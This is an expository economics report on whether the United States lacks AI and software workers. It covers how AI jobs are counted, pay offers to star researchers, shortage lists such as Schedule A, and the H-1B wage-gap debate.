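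Rathinam and Kinoshita (2026), in *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, count only jobs that contribute directly to building AI systems and need specialised knowledge. They include a business analyst who helps data scientists build an AI product, but not one who makes dashboards and knows roughly what machine learning is. Experts labelled 1,023 job advertisements by hand, and the team used them to write more than 60 rules for training a classifier, which sorted 484.6 million American advertisements.

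| Definition | Advertisements, January 2010 to February 2026 | Workers in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in an AI-related occupation (CSET's old method) | 80 million | 28 million |
| Jobs that build AI systems (Rathinam and Kinoshita) | 1.6 million | 519,000 |

The smaller count could still be too high. In a test on 108 advertisements, the classifier found 43 of the 45 AI jobs but wrongly included seven of the other 63. Its error rate on ordinary advertisements must be much lower, or it would have counted tens of millions of AI jobs. But wrongly including even one in a thousand advertisements for other jobs would add about 480,000 false AI jobs, 30% of the total, and a test on 108 advertisements is far too small to detect an error rate that low.

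Many other researchers, including those at Stanford, Brookings and the OECD, count a job advertisement as an AI job if it mentions any keyword from a list of AI skills. Suppose 1,000 firms each advertise for an accountant every year, and in the second year 300 of them add "experience with ChatGPT". A keyword count shows 300 new AI jobs, though the firms want the same number of accountants for much the same work.

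Job titles are not much more reliable. Rathinam and Kinoshita found that 94% of advertisements for machine-learning engineers were for jobs building AI systems, compared with only 66% of those for general "artificial intelligence engineers" and 52% of those for data scientists.

### Researchers who train the leading models

Older evidence for a shortage was strongest for researchers. Using data for 2015 to 2019, CSET judged that employers probably wanted more computer and information research scientists than they could get, because employment and pay in that occupation had grown extremely fast. It thought training was meeting demand for software developers and data scientists, though CSET's *U.S. AI Workforce Policy Recommendations* later called the evidence on them mixed. Demand for the AI workforce, broadly defined, had grown no faster than demand for all workers, so the overall figure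 did not show that one occupation, research scientists, appeared to be short of workers.

New researchers mostly come from doctoral programmes. The Survey of Earned Doctorates, run by the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), has always had a response rate above 90%, according to the National Academies' *Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (2025). Its latest count, for 2024, was 295 doctorates in artificial intelligence, up from 167 in 2021, and 220 in data mining and machine learning (NCSES, *Research doctorate recipients, by detailed field of doctorate*).

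Those two fields produced 464 doctorates in 2022. Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025) gives 4,854 "AI-relevant" doctorates for the same year, about ten times as many. That is more than the 4,331 doctorates earned in all of computing, mathematics and statistics, so it must include many people whose work has little to do with AI. The count of 464 is too low, because many people who write a thesis on neural networks get a degree in computer science or statistics. The yearly supply of new AI researchers is therefore between about 500 and 5,000.

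People on temporary visas earned 345 of the 515 doctorates in the two AI fields in 2024, or 67%, according to NCSES's *Research doctorate recipients, by detailed field of doctorate, citizenship status, ethnicity*. That is a slightly larger share than in computing as a whole. Of the visa holders in computing who already had a definite job or research post, 90% had it in the United States, according to NCSES's *Doctorate Recipients from U.S. Universities*.

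Fewer stay for long. NCSES's *U.S. stay rates for S&E doctorates holding temporary U.S. visas* (2026) finds that 75% of those who earned computing and mathematics doctorates in 2017 to 2019 were still in the country in 2023. If 75% of the 345 visa holders and all the other graduates stay, the class of 2024 adds about 430 specialists to the American workforce. If 50% of the visa holders stayed, it would add about 340, a fifth fewer. Visa rules therefore affect the supply of researchers much more than the supply of ordinary developers.

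Demand for new researchers has been strong but not extreme. Among 2025 computing PhD graduates whose destinations their departments knew, 61.7% went to industry and only 0.7% were unemployed, according to the Computing Research Association's *Doctoral Programs*. Destinations were unknown for more than a quarter of the class. At departments the association has followed since 2020, industry's share fell from 63.1% in 2022 to 54.8% in 2024, then recovered to 61.4% in 2025. That share would probably have grown steadily if companies had been desperate for researchers in general.

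Laboratories rarely publish how many researchers they employ, so the best-known evidence of their demand is what they offer to pay.

### The offers of 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta had offered many of his staff packages of around $100 million. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) cited a WIRED report of offers of up to $300 million over four years. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* counts at least 16 scientists and engineers Meta hired from rivals, ten of them from OpenAI, and notes that Meta offered none of them $300 million. According to a leaked account in *Meta is offering multi-million pay for AI researchers*, Meta's technology chief told staff that the sums were not signing bonuses and implied that only a few candidates for very senior posts might have had such offers.

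Some individual pay packages are better documented. Bloomberg reported that Ruoming Pang, who had led Apple's AI models team, would get more than $200 million over several years at Meta. Fortune (2025) compares this with median yearly pay of about $400,000 for Meta's research scientists. *How Sky-High AI Pay Warps Science* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) cites a reported offer of $250 million over four years to a start-up's co-founder. For comparison, the median chief executive in the S&P index made $17.1 million in 2024, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025).

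Nearly all of this evidence comes from press reports, not contracts, and much of the money is in shares. Altman also had a reason to make a rival look desperate. The reports are consistent, though, that a handful of people got nine-figure offers and that money was not always enough to recruit people. Fortune (2025) reports that Meta failed to win over Noam Brown of OpenAI and Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google.

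### A small edge worth a great deal

These offers look like a sign of an extreme shortage, but they could also be an example of what the economist Sherwin Rosen called superstar economics. *The Economics of Superstars* (1981) explains why a few performers earn much more than others who are nearly as good. A slightly better singer gains little in a room of 50 people but a great deal from records that millions buy, because the small difference in quality applies to every copy. Similarly, a small difference in quality between AI researchers matters more when their laboratory has more computing power.

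Suppose, with invented figures, that three laboratories spend $10 billion, $5 billion and $1 billion a year on computing. Good researchers are easy to hire at $1 million a year, but one star would make a laboratory's computing 2% more productive than a good researcher would. The star is therefore worth an extra $200 million a year to the largest laboratory, $100 million to the next and $20 million to the smallest. The second laboratory would pay up to $101 million, which is a good researcher's salary plus the extra $100 million, so the largest can hire the star by offering slightly more.

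If a second star appears, the two largest laboratories can each hire one. Only the smallest then bids against them, and each star earns a little over $21 million. Adding a thousand good researchers instead would not change the stars' pay, and good researchers would have trouble finding work. Training more people would lower the top offers only if it produced more stars.

In this example there is no shortage of researchers in the economist's sense, because any laboratory can hire as many good ones as it wants at the going wage. In a general shortage, ordinary researchers' pay would rise too. Pang's package, if it runs for four years, is worth $50 million a year, or 125 times the median for Meta's research scientists. A gap that wide suggests that laboratories are competing for a few people. But the median researcher also earns about three times the median developer's salary, so there may be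 some shortage as well. Testing that would require several years of data on ordinary AI researchers' pay, which official statistics don't provide.

Rosen's account assumes that buyers can recognise the better performer. A laboratory can't measure in advance how much better one researcher is than another, so some offers may be mistakes. Meta may also have been paying for knowledge of how rivals train their models, or for someone whom other good people would follow. In any of these cases, more graduates would not have lowered the offers much.

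The top offers are therefore weak evidence of a typical AI engineer's prospects. If a company with 1,000 AI engineers earning $250,000 each hires five stars at $50 million each, average pay nearly doubles to about $498,000, while the median stays at $250,000. A typical engineer's pay depends on how many others can do the same job, while a star's depends on the gap between that person and the next best and on the size of the budgets involved.

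### Engineers who build products on the models

Demand for AI engineers has grown. Rathinam and Kinoshita counted 331,445 advertisements for AI development jobs in 2025, which was 0.8% of all American advertisements that year, compared with 0.3% for the whole period since 2010. Recruiters also report surging demand for "forward-deployed engineers", who set up AI systems for customers. Advertisements for them grew 8.5-fold in a year on the recruiting network Paraform, according to LeadDev's *The AI talent story everyone is missing* (2026), although some of that increase could come from growth in the network or from old jobs being renamed.

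Dividing the 331,445 advertisements by the 519,000 workers gives 0.64 advertisements per worker, more than twice the rate for the whole economy. This ratio cannot show a shortage of AI workers because of how Rathinam and Kinoshita estimated their number. They had no direct count, so for each occupation they took the share of advertisements that were for AI development and assumed that the same share of its workers did that work. If 20% of advertisements for data engineers are for AI jobs, 20% of data engineers count as AI workers, even if employers fill none of those posts. Within any occupation, the number of advertisements per worker is therefore always the same for AI workers as for their colleagues, however scarce AI workers are.

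Other evidence mildly supports employers, who still often say their AI teams are too small, though less often than in 2025. But people in related jobs can move into AI engineering fairly easily. An experienced developer can learn to build on someone else's model without a doctorate, so high pay should draw people in within a year or two.

### People asked to use AI, and what it pays

The largest group is people who only need to use AI tools. About 7.2% of workers list at least one AI skill, according to Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker*. If that share held for the whole American workforce, it would be roughly 12 million people. Demand is rising quickly, including in entry-level jobs, according to a CNBC report cited in CSET's *Entry-level jobs calling for AI skills nearly doubled from a year ago* (2026). But a dynamic shortage requires supply to respond slowly, and most office workers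 can learn to use a chatbot or coding assistant in weeks.

Reports of a large pay premium for AI skills usually rely on job advertisements that mention those skills. PwC put the premium at 56% in its *Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2025), and Lightcast put it at 28% the same year. *The Demand for AI Skills in the Labor Market* (Alekseeva, Azar and colleagues, 2021) found a premium of 11% among advertisements from the same firm and 5% among those with the same job title.

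The pay premium for AI skills shrinks when similar jobs are compared, because employers ask for those skills more often in jobs that already pay well. Suppose senior posts pay $170,000 and junior posts $110,000, whether or not they mention AI. If 80% of the advertisements that mention AI are for senior posts, they average $158,000. If 40% of the other advertisements are for senior posts, they average $134,000. The apparent premium is 18%, though no employer in this example pays more for AI skills.

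The study by Alekseeva and colleagues covers 2010 to 2019, when an AI skill usually meant being able to build a model. Today's keyword counts also include prompt writing, so a wage premium based on them combines a skill that takes years to learn with one that takes days. The premium for using AI will probably fade as more people learn to do it.

### Whether supply is catching up

The number of new AI specialists is still rising. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) found that master's degrees in AI nearly doubled between 2022 and 2023, and the Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* found that doctorates in all of computing rose 14.4% in 2025. But the survey also found 15.0% fewer new master's students and 12.8% fewer new doctoral students than a year before. The smaller master's class will reach employers in about 2027 and the smaller doctoral class around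 2031.

The number of doctoral students fell because departments admitted fewer people, probably due to tighter research money and visa rules. Applications for computing doctorates at the departments the association follows rose between 2022 and 2025, by 88% among foreign applicants and 44% among domestic ones. High pay can't bring more students into the field if universities have no more places. It may even reduce the number of places, since, as Sanders and Schneier warn, companies are drawing away the academics who would supervise students.

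Retraining could fill much of the gap. In 2024 American universities awarded 3,936 doctorates in physics, mathematics and statistics, more than seven times the number in the two AI fields. Many of these graduates already know the mathematics that machine learning requires.

Automation may change demand before the next doctoral students graduate, because language models increasingly help with research as well as code. Suppose a laboratory has the computing power to run 1,000 experiments a year. If each engineer can run ten, it needs 100 engineers. If AI agents let each engineer run 40, it needs only 25 unless it buys more computing power. Choosing the right experiments would be as valuable as before, so automation could end any shortage of engineers who run experiments while laboratories keep bidding for the few people they trust to choose them. If agents also become better at choosing, those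 few would lose their pay premium too.

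## Official shortage lists and composite indices

A government that makes visas easier to get for scarce workers has to decide which workers are scarce, even when unemployment and pay give conflicting evidence. Officials and researchers combine the measures, either by requiring an occupation to pass several tests or by averaging its scores on all of them. The two methods can give different results for software developers. On data up to 2019, developers fail a well-known set of tests but would have qualified for a proposed American shortage list that uses averages.

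### Veneri's three hurdles

In 1999, when the press was full of stories about missing computer workers, Veneri checked 68 occupations against government data for 1992 to 1997. An occupation had to clear three hurdles:

- Its employment grew at least 50% faster than the average for all workers.
- Its pay grew at least 30% faster than average.
- Its unemployment rate in 1995 to 1997 was at least 30% below average.

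Total employment grew by 9.9% over the period, median pay rose by 13.0%, and unemployment averaged 5.1%. To meet the shortage criteria, an occupation therefore needed employment growth of at least 14.9%, a pay rise of at least 16.9% and unemployment of 3.6% or less. Veneri called these cut-offs somewhat arbitrary and set them high to exclude borderline cases.

Seven occupations passed: management analysts, special education teachers, dental hygienists, marketing managers, airline pilots, purchasing agents and mechanical engineers. Veneri found independent reports of a shortage only for special education teachers. The two occupations that employers complained about most loudly failed.

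| Occupation | Job growth | Pay growth | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed to pass | 14.9% | 16.9% | 3.6% or less |
| Special education teachers | 43.8% | 24.2% | 1.6% |
| Systems analysts and computer scientists | 77.2% | 13.3% | 1.4% |
| Computer programmers | 13.4% | 22.6% | 1.7% |

Systems analysts failed the pay test, and programmers narrowly failed the jobs test. These results depend partly on where the official classification divides the two occupations. Together they had 49% more jobs in 1997 than in 1992. Their average pay growth was 17.5% when weighted by the number of workers in 1992, which passes, but 16.5% when weighted by the number in 1997, which fails.

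The choice of survey matters even more. Veneri used job figures from the household survey, but the article also gives growth from the employer survey for 1992 to 1996. With the employer figures, only pilots and dental hygienists still pass. Even special education teachers fail, because their jobs grew 13.9%, short of the required 14.7%.

The pay hurdle can also miss a real shortage. In the late 1980s, hospitals nationwide said they could not find enough nurses, and Congress passed laws to help. Nurses' inflation-adjusted pay had stagnated between 1984 and 1988, so the test would not have identified a shortage. Hospitals then raised pay and recruited harder, and by 1992 the complaints had stopped. A test that requires fast pay growth may identify a shortage only after employers have started to fix it. Veneri concluded that such figures cannot identify a shortage on their own and recommended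 studying one occupation at a time.

### Software developers since 2015

Between 2015 and 2019, the number of full-time software developers rose by about 33%, from 1,287,000 to 1,714,000, and their median weekly pay rose by 12.6%, from $1,682 to $1,894, according to FRED. Over the same years, the number of all full-time workers rose by about 8%, and their median pay by 13.3%.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Median weekly earnings of full-time wage and salary workers by detailed occupation* reports 1,742,000 full-time developers in 2020, among 110.4 million full-time workers with median earnings of $984 a week. By 2025, there were 121.5 million full-time workers with median earnings of $1,204 a week, according to the Bureau's *Usual Weekly Earnings of Wage and Salary Workers* (2026).

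Two of the developers' figures for the later period, full-time employment and pay, are estimates. About 2.25 million people worked as developers in 2025. If 93% of them were full-time employees, as in computing and mathematical jobs generally, full-time employment rose 20% to about 2.09 million. For pay, the table uses the median for all computing and mathematical jobs, which rose from $1,633 to $2,015. Developers make up about a third of that group.

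| Period and measure | Developers | All workers | Needed to pass | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–19, jobs | +33.2% | about +8% | about +12% | pass |
| 2015–19, pay | +12.6% | +13.3% | +17.4% | fail |
| 2020–25, jobs | about +20% | +10.1% | +15.1% | pass |
| 2020–25, pay | about +23% | +22.4% | +29.1% | fail |
| 2025, unemployment | 3.3% | 4.3% | 3.0% or less | fail |

An occupation must meet every criterion, so the pay figure alone rules developers out for 2015 to 2019. To meet the pay criterion in the later period, their median would have had to reach about $2,480 a week. That is very unlikely, because developers' pay in the employer survey has risen more slowly than prices since 2022. The unemployment result is less certain because it uses one year of data, whereas Veneri averaged three.

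Computer programmers also fail, for partly different reasons. The number working full-time fell from 388,000 in 2020 to 352,000 in 2025, according to FRED, and their pay rose by about 24% over the same period. But their 2025 unemployment rate of 2.2%, about half the average, easily passed.

The 2015 to 2019 result is more telling because those were good years for developers. The tight labour market was also raising pay at the bottom, which could make all workers the wrong comparison, but comparing developers with graduates does not support the claim of a shortage either. From 2010 to 2019, developers' pay rose by 22% before inflation and graduates' by 19%, so developers' pay grew about 14% faster, not 30%.

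### America's frozen list and a proposal to replace it

The United States has had an official shortage list, called Schedule A, since 1965. An employer sponsoring a foreign worker for a green card, which gives permanent residence, must normally pass a labour market test by advertising the job, including in newspapers, and showing that no qualified American is available. In December 2023 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that favours more skilled immigration, estimated that this takes at least 12 to 15 months. Employers hiring for a Schedule A occupation can skip the test. The list does not increase the number of green cards, so it mainly affects who gets them sooner.

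The list originally included engineers, physicists and mathematicians, but since 1991 its shortage section has contained only nurses and physical therapists. The Center for Global Development's *Helping Tackle Labor Shortages with Data* suggests that updating the list takes a lot of work, and that officials have struggled to find a method that does not depend on what employers tell them.

The Institute's proposed Help Wanted Index ranks about 400 occupations on each of ten indicators and takes a simple average of the ten ranks. It does not use testimony from employers.

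| Subject | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Pay | Change in median pay over one year; change over three years; how much more workers earn than people of the same age, sex, region and industry |
| People without work | Unemployment rate; unemployment rate three years earlier; share of the occupation's workers who are unemployed or have left the labour force |
| Demand and movement | Job advertisements per worker; employment growth over one year; growth in paid hours over three years; share of workers who change jobs in a year |

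The Institute weighted all ten indicators equally because, as Britain's Migration Advisory Committee had pointed out, there is no theory for choosing other weights. But three of the ten are overlapping counts of people without work, so joblessness gets 30% of the total weight and job advertisements only 10%. The pay premium raises the rank of any well-paid occupation, whether or not employers can fill its posts.

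Averaging also lets strength on one measure offset weakness on another. Suppose one occupation ranks first in the country on both one-year and three-year pay growth but 200th on the other eight indicators. Its average rank is (2 × 1 + 8 × 200)/10, or 160. An occupation that ranks 150th on all ten indicators would rank higher overall, though most economists would look for a shortage in the one with the fastest pay growth.

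A ranking does not show where the shortages stop, so the Institute needed a cut-off. In 2021, about 8% of the workforce was in occupations with unemployment below 1.8%, a threshold the Institute calls arbitrary. The Institute then added occupations from the top of the ranking until they covered the same share of the workforce. The resulting 28 occupations included registered nurses, surgeons, electrical engineers, lawyers and human resources workers, and accounted for about 6% of applications under the labour market test. An earlier ranking, which the economist Malcolm Cohen produced for a proposed update in the 1990s, would have qualified 96 of 193 occupations.

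No computing occupation was among the 28. The Institute also calculated what the list would have been in earlier years:

| Year | Places on the list | Computing occupations and their ranks |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 38 | Research scientists (38th) |
| 2016 | 62 | Systems and security analysts (45th) |
| 2019 | 92 | Research scientists (32nd), developers and programmers (43rd), information systems managers (47th), systems and security analysts (51st) |
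| 2021 | 28 | None |

Developers would therefore have qualified in 2019, even though they fail Veneri's test for that year. In an average, low unemployment and high pay can offset ordinary pay growth, but Veneri's test has three separate thresholds and an occupation must pass each one. Developers were not on the 2021 list, although employers were advertising for them at close to a record rate. National unemployment was higher that year, which shortened the list, so developers would have dropped off even if they had stayed in 43rd place. Their absence therefore doesn't mean they had become easier to hire.

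### What happens when the weights change

A month after its report, the Institute for Progress released an interactive version, described in *Create Your Own Data-Driven Update to Schedule A* (2024). Users can set their own weights and cut-off and see the resulting list. In the invented example above, raising the weight on each of the two pay-growth measures from 10% to 20%, and splitting the remaining 60% equally among the other measures, improves the first occupation's average rank from 160 to 120. That puts it ahead of the occupation that ranks 150th on every measure.

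The Institute's report shows with real data how much the choice of weights can matter. The Institute ran a second version based on the British government's indicators, which amounts to giving zero weight to three of the ten indicators, namely both unemployment rates and the rate of job changing. For 2021, the two lists share 20 occupations, but in the second version registered nurses drop out and computer hardware engineers enter at 10th. For 2019, developers and programmers move up from 43rd to 18th.

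The difference is hard to believe for earlier years. For 2013, the main index ranks miscellaneous food-service workers, fishing and hunting workers, and cafeteria attendants highest, but none of them is on the British-style list, which actuaries lead. The report's main text treats low unemployment as a sign of shortage, while a note in its appendix states the reverse. The note may just be badly worded. If the calculation also had the sign reversed, that would help explain why occupations with such high unemployment ranked at the top.

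### Britain's committee

Britain gave the job to the Migration Advisory Committee, a group of academic experts. Under the system the Institute describes, the committee first used nine statistical indicators, including pay growth, vacancies and new hires, to decide whether an occupation was short of workers. It then used evidence from employers and other interested groups to consider whether immigration was a sensible way to fill the gap. An occupation could therefore meet the statistical test for a shortage and still stay off the list, for example because employers could reasonably train people instead.

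From October 2019, the British shortage list covered all programmer and software developer jobs. At first, being listed exempted employers from a labour market test and from the cap on skilled visas. Britain abolished the test and the cap in 2021, which left lower visa fees and a lower minimum salary as the main benefits of being listed.

In October 2023 the committee recommended abolishing the list because it had found that the lower salary minimum was hurting British workers. Without the lower minimum, it saw little point in listing occupations that paid more than the general minimum of £26,200, as software jobs usually do. The government replaced the list in April 2024 with a shorter one that left developers out, but this was not a finding that a shortage of developers had ended. Since July 2025 the main skilled visa has been mostly for graduate-level jobs, with a separate temporary shortage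 list for jobs below that level. British employers can therefore still sponsor developers at the required salary without anyone deciding whether developers are scarce.

### Australia's lists

Australia also combines statistics with consultation, but it keeps shortage assessments more separate from visa decisions. Jobs and Skills Australia rates occupations every year, using its employer surveys and other labour market data. Ministers then decide which occupations qualify for which visas. The Institute reports that business groups have complained that they can't find out why an occupation was added or removed.

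Software occupations have usually been on Australia's visa lists. In September 2020 the government chose 17 occupations whose visa applications it would process first during the pandemic, including software engineers and developer programmers. Both were also on the much longer Core Skills Occupation List of December 2024. A long list that ministers revise only occasionally is a poor guide to the current market. Australian technology vacancies have fallen recently, but that doesn't prove the listing was wrong, because employers may still struggle to find experienced people.

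Other countries use different criteria. Austria lists an occupation if there are fewer than 1.5 job seekers for each reported vacancy, which is easy to check but doesn't account for pay. Singapore considers whether an occupation matters to its economic plans and whether the industry has committed to training local people. Its list includes technology jobs, particularly in AI. The training condition is unusual and addresses a common complaint that shortage lists let employers put off training indefinitely.

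### What an index can settle

An index is most useful for checking claims that rest only on employers' complaints. American restaurants often say they cannot find staff, but cooks, dishwashers and waiters all ranked in the lower half of the Institute's index. Waiters changed jobs often, but no other indicator suggested a shortage. Applying one method to every occupation also makes it harder for a well-organised industry to get onto a shortage list by lobbying.

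But a ranking is relative, so some occupation would come first even in a depression when no employer was short of workers. The average rank also doesn't estimate how many workers are missing. Only the cut-off in the Institute's method depends on the strength of the whole labour market.

Choosing the cut-off also requires a judgement about which mistake is worse. One that is too generous lets employers skip the labour market test in occupations where Americans are looking for work, while one that is too strict makes firms with real shortages wait a year or more needlessly. A trade union and a hospital could therefore agree on the index figures and still want different cut-offs.

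The designers of a list must also decide how quickly it should respond to changes in the labour market. The Institute deliberately included older data, because a list that changed every year would be of little use to people planning to emigrate. But its 2023 proposal used figures for 2021, and software job advertisements peaked and collapsed in between. The index also leaves out the wider benefits of an occupation's work. The Institute notes that the index misses AI researchers for this reason, and thinks the law might allow officials to count such benefits. Schedule A would then partly list shortages measured against a social goal.

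For software, the hardest choice is which workers to count as one occupation, and it comes before any weighting. The Institute's data group developers, programmers and web developers together and do not separate beginners from experienced staff. If a shortage of senior developers put that group on Schedule A, an employer could also skip the labour market test when filling a junior post, for which there are plenty of unemployed graduates.

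## The dispute over the H-1B visa

Employers who sponsor a green card must normally look for an American worker first, unless the job is on Schedule A, but most employers who hire through the H-1B visa don't have to. Congress created the visa in 1990 for fields where the country seemed to have too few skilled people, but the law does not require anyone to check that a field is short of workers before an employer hires. The programme therefore produces no official measure of a shortage, and each side in the dispute has supplied its own.

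### How the visa works

The H-1B visa is for jobs that normally need at least a bachelor's degree. It lasts up to three years, and the employer can usually renew it once. Private companies share 65,000 new visas a year, and a further 20,000 go to people with a master's degree or doctorate from an American university. Universities and some research bodies are exempt from this cap and hire about 25,000 more people a year, according to *The H-1B Wage Gap, Visa Fees, and Employer Demand* (Borjas, 2026). Borjas, a Harvard economist, estimates that about 680,000 people held the visa in 2024. Software developers made up 38% of new hires under the cap in fiscal years 2021 to 2024.

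A private employer goes through four steps:

1. In March, it registers the person it wants to hire and pays a fee of $215.
2. If employers register more people than there are visas, as they have every year since fiscal 2014, the immigration agency holds a lottery.
3. A winning employer files a Labor Condition Application with the Labor Department. It promises to pay the worker at least what it pays similar colleagues or the prevailing wage for the occupation and area, whichever is higher. It also promises that the hire will not harm the working conditions of similar staff.
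4. The employer then sends the immigration agency a petition with the worker's name and salary. The job can start on 1 October, when the government's fiscal year begins.

The Labor Department has seven days to certify the application, and it checks only for missing information and obvious errors.

The prevailing wage has four levels, which depend on how much experience, education and responsibility the job requires. Level I is at about the 17th percentile of local pay in the occupation, Level II at the 34th, Level III at the 50th and Level IV at the 67th. An employer can therefore legally pay an entry-level developer less than about five in six local developers earn.

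A few employers face a labour market test. If a firm has more than 50 staff and at least 15% of them hold H-1B visas, it must declare that it has tried to recruit Americans and has not displaced any. But the requirement doesn't apply to visa holders who have a master's degree or earn at least $60,000, a figure Congress set in 1998. Nine in ten American developers earned more than $82,460 in 2025, so the exemption covers almost everyone in software.

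### What each side counts

| Measure | Figure | Argument it supports |
|---|---|---|
| People registered for the cap, fiscal 2026 | about 336,000 for 85,000 places | Employers cannot find enough people at home |
| Unemployment in computing, 2025 | 3.3%, against 4.3% nationally | Computing workers are scarce |
| Unemployment of recent computer science graduates, 2024 | 7.0% | Americans are available for the jobs |
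| H-1B pay against all US-born workers, 2024 | $120,000 against $67,000 | Visa holders are highly skilled |
| H-1B pay against similar Americans | from 15% less to 6% more | Either side, depending on the study |
| H-1B pay against colleagues in the same firm | about 10% less, in accounting | Employers underpay visa holders |
| Posts at the two lowest wage levels | 60% to over 80% | Employers use the visa for cheap labour |
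| H-1B pay at some outsourcing firms | over 35% less than similar Americans | Employers use the visa for cheap labour |

Unemployment figures have another weakness in the H-1B dispute. Visa holders who lose their jobs generally have 60 days to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country, so few count as unemployed for long. This makes the computing labor market look slightly tighter than it is. If two-thirds of the 680,000 visa holders work in computing and none are unemployed, the unemployment rate for everyone else in the field is about 3.5% instead of 3.3%.

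### Applications above the cap

Employers often treat the queue for visas as proof of a shortage. According to *Immigrant-Native Wage Gaps and Immigration Tariffs* (Clemens 2026), about 57,600 employers registered some 336,000 people in the lottery for fiscal 2026, and most of these employers sought just one worker. U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services selected about 120,000 people, more than the cap, because employers never file petitions for some of those selected.

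The queue shows excess demand for visas, which isn't the same as excess demand for workers. Suppose 200 qualified Americans apply for 100 posts, but the employers would rather give 60 of the posts to foreign graduates, perhaps because the graduates are slightly better, already work there as trainees or cost less. The employers enter those 60 graduates in the visa lottery. If none of the graduates wins a visa, the employers fill all 100 posts with Americans. Borjas similarly concludes from the queue that visa holders must be cheaper than similar Americans, more productive, or both.

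The length of the queue also depends on the rules for joining it. Until 2024, a person registered by several firms had a better chance in the lottery. In the fiscal 2024 lottery, employers made about 759,000 eligible registrations for 446,000 people. The agency then gave each person one chance, however many firms registered them. A year later it raised the registration fee from $10 to $215, and the number of people registered fell from about 442,000 to 336,000. Weak hiring probably explains part of that fall, but some employers may have been registering people they had little intention of hiring. Borjas's figure of 450,000 workers a year between 2021 and 2026 seems to be an average of registrations, which counts some people more than once.

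Changes in demand for visas are more informative than the size of the queue. Congress raised the cap to 195,000 a year for fiscal 2001 to 2003, but after the technology crash employers used only about 79,000 places in fiscal 2002. Demand for visas fell with demand for programmers, which suggests that employers use the programme partly to expand in good times, but does not show that they had run out of Americans to hire in the boom.

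### The two lowest wage levels

The Economic Policy Institute's best-known evidence comes from a 2020 study by Daniel Costa and Ron Hira, which found that employers had assigned 60% of H-1B jobs to wage Level I or II, both below the local median for the occupation. Both large technology companies and outsourcing firms did this. Costa and Hira concluded that the rules let employers undercut local pay, and that a wage at the 17th percentile is not really a prevailing wage.

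David Bier of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that favours freer immigration, replied that year that 78% of H-1B employers offered more than the required minimum. This is compatible with Costa and Hira's finding that the legal minimum is low. Bier's figure doesn't show that the pay is fair, though, because it would include an employer who offered only $1,000 above a very low minimum.

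The share at the two lowest levels has since become even higher in the data for private employers. In the first version of the paper, Borjas found that over 80% of the people hired under the cap in fiscal 2021 to 2024 were at Levels I and II. But the level is a poor guide to pay. Amazon's main retail and services company placed between 50% and 60% of its visa hires at Level I, yet the revised version finds that it paid them substantially more than similar Americans.

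Borjas also built an index of skill from each worker's education, age, sex and occupation, and found that nearly three-quarters of visa holders ranked above the median American graduate. He takes the contrast with the wage levels as evidence that the levels misrepresent skill. Some contrast is inevitable, however, because the index compares developers, who are well paid, with graduates in every occupation, while the wage levels compare them only with other developers nearby. A 25-year-old programmer in San Francisco can easily rank high on the index and low among local programmers.

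New graduates of any nationality normally start near the bottom of their occupation's pay range, so a programme that admits many of them will have many workers at Level I. The 60% figure is good evidence that the legal minimum protects local pay only weakly, but showing underpayment requires comparing visa holders with Americans who have similar experience.

### One worker, five comparisons

The table uses the example of a hypothetical 26-year-old developer in Dallas with a master's degree, an H-1B visa and a salary of $105,000. Its figures are invented, except for the median for US-born workers, which comes from He and Ozimek of the Economic Innovation Group.

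| Compared with | Their pay | The visa holder earns |
|---|---|---|
| The median US-born worker | $67,000 | 57% more |
| The legal minimum, at Level II | $98,000 | 7% more |
| The median developer in Dallas | $125,000 | 16% less |
| US-born Dallas developers aged 26 with a master's degree | $102,000 | 3% more |
| US-born colleagues who started the same job that month | $110,000 | 5% less |

An employers' group could use the first comparison to call the visa holder a highly paid specialist, while a union could use the third to call the same person cheap labour. But the first partly reflects education, since most US-born workers have no degree, and the third partly reflects experience, since the median developer in Dallas has many more years of it than the visa holder.

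The last comparison matters most under the law because the employer has promised to pay the H-1B worker at least as much as it pays similar colleagues. In this example, the employer may have broken that promise even though it pays more than the prevailing wage, unless the colleagues had more experience or better qualifications. This comparison is the hardest for an outsider to make because it requires the firm's payroll records.

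### The newest estimates of the pay gap

Until recently researchers could seldom make even the fourth comparison, because household surveys don't ask about visas. Bloomberg News then obtained the government's records of individual H-1B petitions. In 2026 three teams matched these records with a survey of Americans and got different answers.

Borjas found that visa holders earned 15.5% less than Americans of the same age, sex and education who worked in the same occupation, industry and metropolitan area. He and Ozimek estimated the gap at about 5%. Clemens, an economist at George Mason University, found that visa holders earned about 6% more. The table shows how Clemens reached that figure by adding one condition at a time.

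| Americans in Clemens's comparison | Visa holders earn |
|---|---|
| All full-time graduates aged 21 to 50 | 17.6% more |
| Those in the same local labour market | 5.7% more |
| Also the same age, sex and education | 10.9% more |
| Also the same occupation | 7.5% less |
| Also the same time with their employer | 1.2% less |
| The same, with base salary compared with base salary | about 6% more |

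H-1B holders earn more than the average graduate because they are concentrated in software, which pays well. When Clemens compares people in the same occupation, the pay gap reverses, and visa holders earn less than the average developer.

Timing is one of several reasons the estimates differ. He and Ozimek criticised Borjas's first version for comparing four years of visa petitions with Americans' pay from a single year, 2023. Between 2020 and 2023, prices rose by 15% and pay in software occupations by almost 19%. A visa holder who earned the American average of $100,000 as a developer in 2020 would therefore seem to earn 16% less than Americans if compared with 2023 pay without any adjustment. Borjas replied that the first version had adjusted for inflation. The revision used survey data from all four years, and the gap hardly changed.

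Borjas still disagrees with He and Ozimek about which year's American pay to compare with a visa holder's pay. He and Ozimek match a petition from spring 2023 with American pay in 2023. Borjas points out that the visa holder could not start before October and earned most of the first year's pay in 2024. Borjas seems right, and He and Ozimek's smaller estimate of the pay gap depends partly on using the earlier year.

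The critics were right about the geography in Borjas's first version, which compared visa holders who worked in a neighbourhood with Americans who lived there and so left out Americans who commuted in. The revision uses metropolitan areas instead. It also compares people within the same industry, which widens the wage gap from just under 14% to 15.5%.

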